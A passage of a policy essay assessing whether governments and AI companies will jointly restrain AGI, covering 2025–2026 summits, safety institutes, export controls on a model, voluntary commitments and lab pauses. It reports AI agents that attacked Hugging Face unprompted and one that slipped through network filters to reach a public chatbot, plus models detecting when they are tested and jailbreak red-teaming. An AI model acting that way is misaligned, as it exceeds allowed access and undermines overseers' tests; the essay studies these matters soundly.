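If Vance had signed, sceptics would probably have dismissed it as empty talk, as they did the Bletchley Declaration, rather than treating it as evidence against their view. His refusal is therefore questionable evidence for that view.

An American refusal to sign can justifiably change a pessimist's confidence in the limits claim more than a signature would, but only if the pessimist thought a signature was more likely. Probability theory requires a person's current confidence to equal the average of the levels they expect to hold after the event, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Suppose a pessimist is 80% confident in the claim and thinks a signature would lower that to 79%. If they are 90% sure that the United States will sign, a refusal should raise their confidence to 89%, because 0.9 × 79 + 0.1 × 89 = 80. If they think the two outcomes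 are equally likely, a refusal should raise it only to 81%. If a signature would not have changed their confidence at all, a refusal should not change it either.

These figures are invented, but they illustrate that the refusal can be much more informative than a signature only to someone who was surprised by it. Few people can have been very surprised in February 2025. Dennis and colleagues had written in January that nobody knew how the incoming administration would engage, "if at all". By the same reasoning, optimists who would have celebrated an American signature have to count its absence as a loss.

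Dennis and colleagues also did something more useful than arguing afterwards. They set out what would count as success before the summit opened:

| Their test for Paris | Result |
|---|---|
| A secure future for the series, with a clear scope, such as the safety of advanced AI | Later hosts came forward, but the scope grew wider |
| Senior American and Chinese engagement, with renewed commitments from both | Vance attended and China signed, but the United States did not |
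| Progress on past safety commitments, and ideally new targets | The official programme left out the companies' follow-up, and the statement set no new safety targets |

By these standards Paris was mostly a failure. Some disappointed European officials told CSIS that they might ask for no more summits. But the three standards concerned keeping the forum going, and a government could have met them all without agreeing to delay any training run. Paris is therefore stronger evidence about whether the summits are useful than about whether states will accept limits.

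### New Delhi

About 300,000 people came to the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It was more of a trade show than a policy conference, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), and Fortune credited it with a "$200 billion boost". India's main theme was how to spread AI's benefits, especially to poorer countries. Bengio presented the new edition of his safety report there, and several panels discussed how to test models that have become too capable for existing tests.

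The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk" or "safety". The endorsing countries mostly "take note" of things such as a charter on access to AI and a playbook on training workers. On security, they recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and suitable policy frameworks. Its demands on frontier developers are even weaker than those in the Paris text.

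The United States and Britain both endorsed the declaration. The American endorsement was a surprise because Common Dreams had reported a day before the declaration's release that the United States would apparently stay out. Kratsios (2026), who led the American delegation, had told the other governments in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, "We totally reject global governance of AI". He praised Vance's attempt to move the conversation from safety to opportunity, and he doubted that the summits' new names were much more than "cosmetic", because too many international meetings still had an atmosphere of fear.

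American policy on international limits was therefore much the same at both summits, but the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration and endorsed the New Delhi one. The most likely reason is the wording, since the New Delhi text refers to "respecting national sovereignty" and does not mention the United Nations, gender equality or linguistic diversity. A government's signature is a poor guide to its policy on limits if it can change while the policy stays the same, so the Paris refusal is much weaker evidence for the limits claim, and the New Delhi endorsement is almost no evidence against it.

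Brookings is a little more hopeful and suggests that the endorsement may show some openness to voluntary cooperation, even though the administration rejects binding rules and new international bodies. That may be right, but a government can cooperate voluntarily for years without accepting the kind of duty the pessimists said it would refuse.

Britain's decision to sign the New Delhi declaration is hard to reconcile with its explanation for refusing to sign in Paris. The declaration is no clearer about global governance than the Paris statement, and it does not discuss national security. If those had been Britain's real standards, it should have refused again. The obvious difference is that the United States also signed in New Delhi. This doesn't prove that Britain followed Washington in Paris, since it may have lowered its expectations or wanted good relations with India. But it makes the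 British refusal much weaker evidence that a major government refused because it wanted something stronger.

China also endorsed the declaration, although almost no one from China attended, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026). Russia and Iran endorsed it too. A text that all these governments accept is unlikely to restrict any of them.

### Turning point or episode

Paris was a turning point for the summit series, though the drift had begun when South Korea widened the agenda. No later host has revived the thresholds. La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) reports that Switzerland has chosen two priorities for the Geneva summit in June 2027: AI as a driver of innovation and social progress, and its trustworthy development and use. The second could include frontier safety. But when the Swiss minister Albert Rösti spoke for about 40 countries at the UN's first Global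 Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, the threats he named were arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

Paris looks more like a temporary lapse in governments' attention to extreme risk. Still, the attention won at Bletchley could lapse within 15 months, which should worry anyone who thought the summits had secured it. Wildeford predicted at the time that the mood would shift again and that the consensus of 2026 would be quite different. The New Delhi summit seemed to prove him wrong, but his prediction looked right by the autumn. In September, 21 national leaders and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI. In November, France and Britain signed the new Paris declaration, which named loss of control over AI as a risk, though the United States again did not sign. The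 head of the French summit had called such dangers science fiction 21 months earlier.

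## What safety institutes can and cannot hold back

While the summits drifted away from extreme risk, the safety institutes kept testing frontier models. They can learn a good deal about a model before its release, but the British and American institutes depend on developers to give them access, and a bad result doesn't oblige anyone to withhold the model. The US government forced a model off the market in June 2026, but it used export controls and acted on a finding from researchers at Amazon.

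### From early access to publication

An institute first needs access to a model. The American institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive their major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Those agreements did not cover every frontier developer.

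On 2 June 2026 President Trump created another route for the government to get early access to models, in an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He told the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, to use classified tests to decide how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers of such models can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners. Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

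Once testers have the model, they try to find out what it can do at its best, which they call elicitation. A model that fails a hacking task at first may succeed with better instructions, more tools or more tries, so a low score can be the result of a weak test rather than a weak model. Testers also attack the safeguards with jailbreaks, techniques for getting a model to do what its developer has tried to block. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total on such attacks before the company released Fable 5 in June 2026. None found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

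A safety institute's testers report to the developer, which decides whether to fix any problems, delay the release or go ahead. An institute that disagrees with the decision can only try to persuade the company or another part of the government.

Governments also control whether an institute can publish its reports, which limits the independent influence it could gain from a bad report that could embarrass a company or alarm its customers. In June 2026, Trump administration officials told the American institute to pause its public reports while they put the executive order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. The institute was still not publishing in November.

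### The institutes in Washington and London

Britain and the United States both took the word "safety" out of their institutes' names in 2025, and Britain replaced it with "security". The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced on 3 June that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick said that national security had been a pretext for "censorship and regulations" and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", according to Executive Gov's *Commerce Dept to Reorganize AI Safety Institute to Advance AI Development*. It is hard to see how the institute had limited anybody, since it tested models by agreement with their developers. A year later the Commerce Department forced a leading American model off the market, citing national security.

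American policy changed along with the names. The Congressional Research Service describes a shift from safety, such as making AI reflect human values, to security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks. The NSA's threshold measures only hacking ability, so a model that is good at deceiving its overseers could still fall below it. The two abilities probably overlap, because a model would need some hacking skill to copy itself without permission, but a test for one can easily miss the other.

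CAISI also lost two leaders in 2026. The administration removed the AI researcher Collin Burns four days after he took charge in April, according to a letter to Lutnick from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (Khanna 2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet 2026). In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described CAISI as "tiny" and said that it still had no permanent leader and that its staff reported to the White House.

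Under the executive order, the NSA's director decides which models cross the threshold. Other departments only consult CAISI's parent agency. The order provided no new funding. In late June the House science committee advanced a bill to write CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Britain's institute has a different weakness because the companies it most needs are American. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models before release. Officials said they wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported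 that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. By 11 October the administration had dropped its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

So a request from Washington was enough to interrupt the work of the institute that came out of the Bletchley summit. If British law had required companies to submit frontier models before selling them in Britain, OpenAI and Anthropic would at least have had to choose between the two governments.

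### Two American releases in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It released Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export-control powers for such a purpose.

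The order followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

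The British and American governments both tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and Anthropic mentions no delay from those tests. CAISI then tested the old and new safeguards during the suspension. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", but CAISI had stopped publishing, so this account of their view comes from the company they were testing. Their view may have helped to bring the model back. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick, in the letter lifting the controls, cited Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future models. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke those promises.

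The next case was OpenAI's GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The request came from two White House offices, not from CAISI, according to Quartz (2026), and Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that about 20 approved companies got the model on 26 June and that a broad release was planned within weeks. OpenAI confirmed in its announcement that it had limited the launch at the government's request.

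A White House official said that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies", according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). That matches the executive order. But OpenAI complied with the government's request exactly two weeks after the government had shut down a rival's model, so it had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion. One of CNBC's unnamed sources expected that the government would have to explicitly approve each partner in future rollouts of this kind.

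The US government can therefore hold back a release, even without a law written for the purpose. But neither delay began with an institute's finding, and neither the order nor the request stopped the companies from training their next models. The complete suspension of Fable 5 was also partly accidental, because the government had only told Anthropic to keep the model from foreigners. With a reliable nationality check, Americans could have kept using it.

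### The international network

The institutes have cooperated more successfully on how to test models. According to NIST, the American and British institutes jointly tested a model before its release. The network also tries to spread common methods among its members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

When the members launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024, they planned to work together on research, testing, guidance and helping more countries take part. In the mission statement that ISED published, they qualified all four plans with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". For example, members could share the results of their domestic tests, but none had to.

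In December 2025 the network's members met in San Diego, dropped "safety" from its name and made Britain its coordinator. The British government presented this as a response to the pace of AI development. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, it also argued that testing builds public trust, which is vital to getting people to use AI. Someone can want better tests for that reason without wanting AI developers to slow down.

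UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes what the members agreed on at that meeting and in their other work. They agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, report their methods so others can repeat it, and estimate how uncertain the results are. Members also thought that tests should cover different languages, because safeguards may work in one and fail in another.

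They did not settle whether a test should rest on a "risk model", a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real-world harm. This may be the most important gap for anyone who wants limits, because a score of 70% on a hacking test is a reason to stop a model only if somebody can explain what a model with that score might do.

In 2026 the network met in Seoul and finished its first guidance document. According to AISI, it covers four subjects:

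- how to define the aim of an evaluation and choose suitable tests;
- how to make the results of different evaluations comparable;
- how to improve elicitation by trying, checking and trying again;
- how to run the tests, keep records and find errors.

The guidance is for outside evaluators, not for developers deciding whether to release a model. It should help institutes produce comparable results, since they may report very different abilities for the same model if one allows a single attempt at each task and another allows ten. But agreeing on a common method is only a coordination game, which needs little enforcement.

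Members of the network have also published their own advice. Canada's institute recommends being open about methods but keeping some details secret, such as test questions about biological weapons. France's institute advises evaluators with limited time to ask first which decision a test will inform and what results would change the next step. These questions are hard for the network itself to answer, because no result obliges any member to act.

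### Does measurement have to come first?

Defenders of the institutes can reply that the institutes are right to start with measurement. Governments cannot enforce a limit on AI without a way to measure whether systems exceed it, so they need people who can do this before they can agree on a limit.

Governments can sometimes restrain AI without an agreed way to measure its abilities or risks. The US government withdrew Fable 5 before anyone had agreed on how to measure the severity of a jailbreak, and the withdrawal worked immediately. A ban on all training above a certain size would not need a test of abilities either.

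The argument over Fable 5 supports a weaker version of the claim. Anthropic complained that the same standard, applied to everyone, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It later proposed scoring each jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's finding would presumably score low on the first measure, if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same. Such a scale could have let the two sides argue about a score before the release, rather than dispute a secret letter afterward.

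Good measurement is close to a precondition for a treaty based on models' abilities. A government can act against a company under its own laws and settle the details later, but two rival governments can't do that to each other. Each would want to know in advance what counts as a breach, and each would have to be able to check the other's models.

The NSA's tests of American models are classified, so another country could not use them to check whether those models were below an agreed line. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu points out that the NSA also sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside check. She proposes using federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money, as independent assessors.

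Better measurement can also help a government to race. The Congressional Research Service reports that on 5 June, three days after the executive order, Trump told the security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". If the NSA finds that a model is unusually good at breaking into computers, it learns that public release may be dangerous, but also that the model would be useful to the government.

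The science of testing may also fail to keep up with AI. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of today's testing. An AGI would very likely be a system that combines a model with tools it can use. The network's members agree that they should test such systems as a whole, but they have not settled how.

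### False reassurance

The institutes could also make limits less likely. If ministers and voters hear that government experts have checked a model, they may see less need for a law, even though the experts had no power to block the model.

How far a clean result should reassure anyone depends on how often the test catches a dangerous model. Suppose that one model in ten has some dangerous ability and that the test never raises a false alarm:

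| Share of dangerous models the test catches | Chance that a model that passes is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 60% | 4.3% |
| 30% | 7.2% |
| 0% | 10% |

In an invented example, if the public thinks a test catches 90% of dangerous models but it catches only 30%, people will underestimate the remaining danger by a factor of about 6.5. The catch rate may also be falling, since Bengio and colleagues found that models more often detect when they are being tested.

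Secrecy makes such mistakes more likely, because outsiders can't estimate the catch rate of a test they know nothing about. By late 2026 the American system was mostly secret. CAISI had stopped publishing, the NSA's threshold was classified, and the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it finished in August, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September. Anthropic cited the governments' tests when it objected to the suspension of Fable 5. The tests were relevant evidence, but the public had to rely on the company's account of the results.

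There is less evidence that the institutes have weakened demands for limits. In 2026 their troubles seem to have strengthened those demands. Senator Budd's office (2026) published his letter to the White House about reports that CAISI had to stop publishing its findings. The House committee's bill would make CAISI permanent, and another bill would require evaluations of certain models before release. Anthropic itself wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law. Nobody knows whether demands for limits would have been stronger without the institutes, so the worry remains plausible but unproven. Publishing test results again would be an easy way to reduce that worry.

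### The four-part test

The institutes do best on the first of the four conditions, because they adjust their methods to one another. They also study frontier models, but their coordination changes how people test those models, not whether anyone builds them. Its depth is therefore close to zero. An agreement among ten institutes on how to keep records doesn't require any developer to build a smaller model or to build one later. Nothing holds the parties to the arrangement either, as Britain found in September.

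The suspension of Fable 5 comes closer. A government legal order made Anthropic withdraw a frontier model from customers for nearly three weeks. But the order involved only one government and one company, and no rival state or developer held back in return, so it barely affects the prediction that states and companies will not *jointly* restrain AGI. Three weeks is also far too short a delay to matter.

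The June slowdown counts slightly against the racing claim. Yudkowsky thought that fear of AI might lead a government to build it faster, but in June fear led the US government to slow two of its leading companies, at some cost to both. The racing response came in July, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model that had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race," according to CNBC. The slowdown is only weak evidence because the administration mainly feared what foreign armies and spies might do with American models, not AI that nobody could control. A government determined to win the race would also have reason to keep its best models at home.

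## What AI companies promised and did

AI companies decide how fast they train their models, so they could slow work on AGI without waiting for governments. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 of them made a promise that comes closer to a limit than any text governments have agreed on. By June 2026, four leading developers had weakened or dropped their own pledges to pause. Three months later, the heads of three of them supported slower development.

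### The White House and Seoul commitments

Seven companies made promises to the US government in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the Biden administration called the commitments "an important first step". The companies undertook to do eight things:

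- attack their own models before release, to find dangerous behaviour;
- share information about risks with governments and one another;
- protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- publish what their models can and cannot do;
- research the harm AI could do to society;
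- use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

A company could meet all eight commitments without delaying a model. The text also did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable, according to AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023).

The July version of the promises covered only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier" (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). A company that had fallen behind could therefore release its next model without the promises applying to it. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best.

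The Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul go further than most other promises in this field, which require a company to test, report or consult. The signatories promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. Because this covers development as well as release, it could apply to an AGI that a company meant to use only in-house. The promise makes no exception for a company whose rivals carry on.

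Each company sets out in its own safety framework which risks it deems "intolerable", as Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* explains. The company also tests its own model against the threshold it has set, judges whether its own safeguards are good enough, and can change the threshold later. This weakens the promise, because a company that never wants to stop can keep it indefinitely by choosing a high enough threshold. The thresholds that ministers planned at Seoul might have provided an outside standard, but governments let that plan lapse before Paris.

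### Who published a framework

The signatories also promised to publish their frameworks by the summit in France, which was held in February 2025, according to *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks that March. More organisations than that had signed by then, as the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records, so a good many signatories had missed the deadline.

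Some signatories still had no adequate framework more than a year later. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, covers seven of the original signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks. The Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had none, and the reviewers told France's Mistral to publish a full one. Apart from a bad grade in the index, neither company seems to have faced any penalty for being 16 months late.

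Anthropic had released its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind a few days before the Seoul summit, so these three leading companies could meet the deadline without publishing anything new. Anthropic's framework already included a promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. The commitment to publish probably had more effect on companies such as Meta and Amazon, which published frameworks only in the last days before the Paris summit.

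### Scores on the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues made the most careful check of the 2023 promises. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and looked for public evidence from 16 companies up to the end of 2024. Two team members separately scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

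The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The results section of the paper also gives 22.9% for this, but five companies without full marks could not have produced an average above 21%.)

These scores measure disclosure, which is a rough guide to conduct. The companies had promised public reporting in only one of the eight commitments, and a company that guards its weights well has some reason not to describe how. Actual compliance was therefore probably higher than 53%. Wang and colleagues accept that companies may have done things they didn't publish, but argue that companies should give public evidence of keeping promises they made publicly.

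High scores need as much caution as low ones. The best average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of the companies made no models of that kind and got their points by default. Every company reported what its models could do, but companies also do this to sell their models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had shared non-public information with the government, and only they had tested for every risk on the White House's list.

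The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, much of the compliance would have happened without the promises. The researchers want companies to report what they changed because of a commitment, which is the information needed to measure its depth.

Even perfect compliance would say little about restraining AGI, because none of the 30 indicators concerns holding a model back.

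### The 2026 grades

The Future of Life Institute's index asks a harder question, whether a company's safety work is good enough. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute campaigns for restraint, and the reviewers chose their own weights, so the grades are opinions. They are still useful beside the earlier scores:

| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Overall grade, 2026 | Safety framework, 2026 | Existential safety, 2026 |
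|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | C | C | D |

The domain grades come from the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary. The other six companies all got an F for existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that could threaten humanity. The companies that best kept their 2023 promises still did poorly when experts graded them on the danger that motivates restraint. The gap between the two assessments mostly reflects how little the companies had promised. It doesn't show that anyone broke a promise, because the assessments measure different things at different times.

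The reviewers also looked at who inside each company could enforce its framework. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which internal body could halt a release without the executives' agreement. xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to any decision about release.

### Pledges that depend on rivals

The frameworks became longer and in some ways better in 2025 and 2026, partly because laws began to require them, but the promise to stop became weaker. Google DeepMind added misalignment and internal use to its framework, and Meta added provisions on loss of control.

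In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework so that it could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

The Future of Life Institute reports that by June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as they approached their red lines. Some had made those pledges depend on what competitors did. The reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and asked Anthropic to reverse the change in the third version of its framework. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable alternative.

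Such clauses are defensible, because if a rival has already released an equally dangerous model without safeguards, one company's caution may prevent little harm and simply move customers to the less careful firm. But when every company reasons this way, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them. Suppose five labs each have a 10% chance in a given year of dropping an important safeguard for reasons of their own, and each would also drop it if any other did. A lab that ignored its rivals would have a 90% chance of keeping the safeguard. With the clauses, it keeps the safeguard only if none of the five lapses, and the chance of that is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With nine labs, the chance is 39%.

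Parties to an agreement are more likely to keep it if each threatens to stop complying when another does. Clauses that tie a company's safeguards to those of its rivals could help in this way if each company also promised to do more when its rivals did more. OpenAI's 2025 clause only lets it do less when a rival does less, and OpenAI alone decides whether the rival's safeguards are comparable.

The clauses show that the companies think holding back alone would hurt them, as the pessimists expected, but not that coordination is hopeless. If its rival pressed on, a lab would want to press on too, both in a Prisoner's Dilemma and in the middle range of Grace's model, where the best choice is to copy the rival. If the rival stopped, the lab would still want to press on in a Prisoner's Dilemma but would want to stop in Grace's middle range, and the clauses don't cover that situation.

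### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI came closest to testing the Seoul promise in August 2026. On 7 August it slowed work on its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026). "Critical" is a threshold in OpenAI's own framework. On 1 September the company said that Astra had reached it and would soon be broadly released. At first, only trusted testers would get the model's strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Astra was on the market by 11 September.

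This is consistent with the Seoul promise, which lets a company go ahead if its safeguards bring the risk back below the threshold. But OpenAI itself made every judgement in the process, and the most serious level in its framework led to restrictions and a delay of some weeks.

OpenAI also paused training twice. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited the evidence about Astra and an incident in which the company's AI agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI was moving resources to safety. That pause covered some of its reinforcement learning and lasted two weeks.

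The September pause was broader. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company expected to have to "hit pause" again, it told Condon in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, with live internet access blocked.

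The pauses do well on one condition of the four-part test and badly on the other three. They stopped frontier development itself, which no summit has done. But OpenAI was reacting to its own accidents, and there is no sign that a rival had asked for the pauses or stopped in return. Nothing held OpenAI to them either, since it chose when to restart. On depth, the two pauses total 25 days, about a seventh of the six months suggested earlier as a minimum worth counting. OpenAI would have spent some of that time on repairs anyway, because it had its own reasons to stop its agents from repeatedly escaping.

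The pauses are some evidence against the simplest version of coordination pessimism, in which a lab always continues whatever happens. OpenAI stopped while its competitors kept training, somewhat to its own disadvantage. Yudkowsky's version is easier to reconcile with the pauses, since he had allowed in 2021 that one or two leading labs might hold back.

### The joint statement on cryptography

On 5 December 2026 the rivals Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. In the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published, the companies say they told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. They are also strengthening safeguards so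 that their models, including those they use internally, don't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The secrecy was a change from July 2026, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks in detail, one on a proposed signature scheme and one on a reduced version of a common cipher. Neither affected any system in use. Anthropic thus withholds such work only when it looks dangerous, which is reassuring, but it might well have done the same without OpenAI.

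The two companies did adjust to each other to some extent, at least by issuing one statement with one deadline. Both plan to move their own systems to newer cryptographic standards by the first half of 2027. Each also depends on the other's silence, because one company's secrecy achieves little if the other publishes an equivalent method. But neither has much to gain by publishing, since both rely on the cryptography in question and would have to answer to the government they had consulted. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the labs working with the Trump administration after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets. This looks much more like a coordination game than a Prisoner's Dilemma, with the government helping both companies settle on the same course.

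The statement fails the test most clearly in what it restricts. The companies agreed to limit what they publish and what their models will help with, but not how capable their next models become. They also endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Anyone citing the statement as evidence that rivals will restrain AGI would have to explain why the rivals used it to argue against slowing research.

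It does show that competing labs can quickly agree on how to handle a dangerous discovery. It also slightly supports the containment claim. Two companies made such discoveries within months of each other, though they don't say whether they found the same weaknesses. They evidently expect that others could make such discoveries too. Their secrecy is meant to give people time to change their systems, but nobody knows how much time it will give them.

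### Offers to slow down together

The September offers expressed a willingness to do more if others did, which the rival clauses had left out. On 11 September 2026, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman had talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. The next day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis had all endorsed the plan or its direction within nine hours. In April, Grace had imagined these four people talking it over.

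Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps, and only the first was unconditional:

1. Anthropic would give outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they could check its training as well as its finished models. Amodei called on governments to require the same of other companies.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
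3. Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He said he had changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate its own development, and because the Hugging Face incident made him worry that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

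An offer to slow down if others do is not credible by itself, because a lab that secretly meant to carry on would make it too. Letting outsiders watch the training is a better signal. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI would allow this too. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. If OpenAI does the same, one company will have changed how outsiders oversee its frontier training because a rival did so first. That would satisfy the first two conditions of the test and help with the fourth.

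Nobody has named a training run that a company has postponed because of the plan, or a date by which a company will postpone one. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported Altman's suggestion that a coordinated plan might come soon. Instead, on 29 September, six companies and President Trump signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

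The companies faced several obstacles to doing more. Competitors that agree to develop products more slowly may break competition law, so Amodei wanted a waiver from the US government. The government opposed a slowdown and had little reason to help. AI companies were also preparing huge stock market listings. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists the main obstacles as Trump's opposition, profit, and competition at home and abroad. So part of the answer to Grace's question is that the four leaders more or less agreed in public, then found that they wanted a government's help to act on it.

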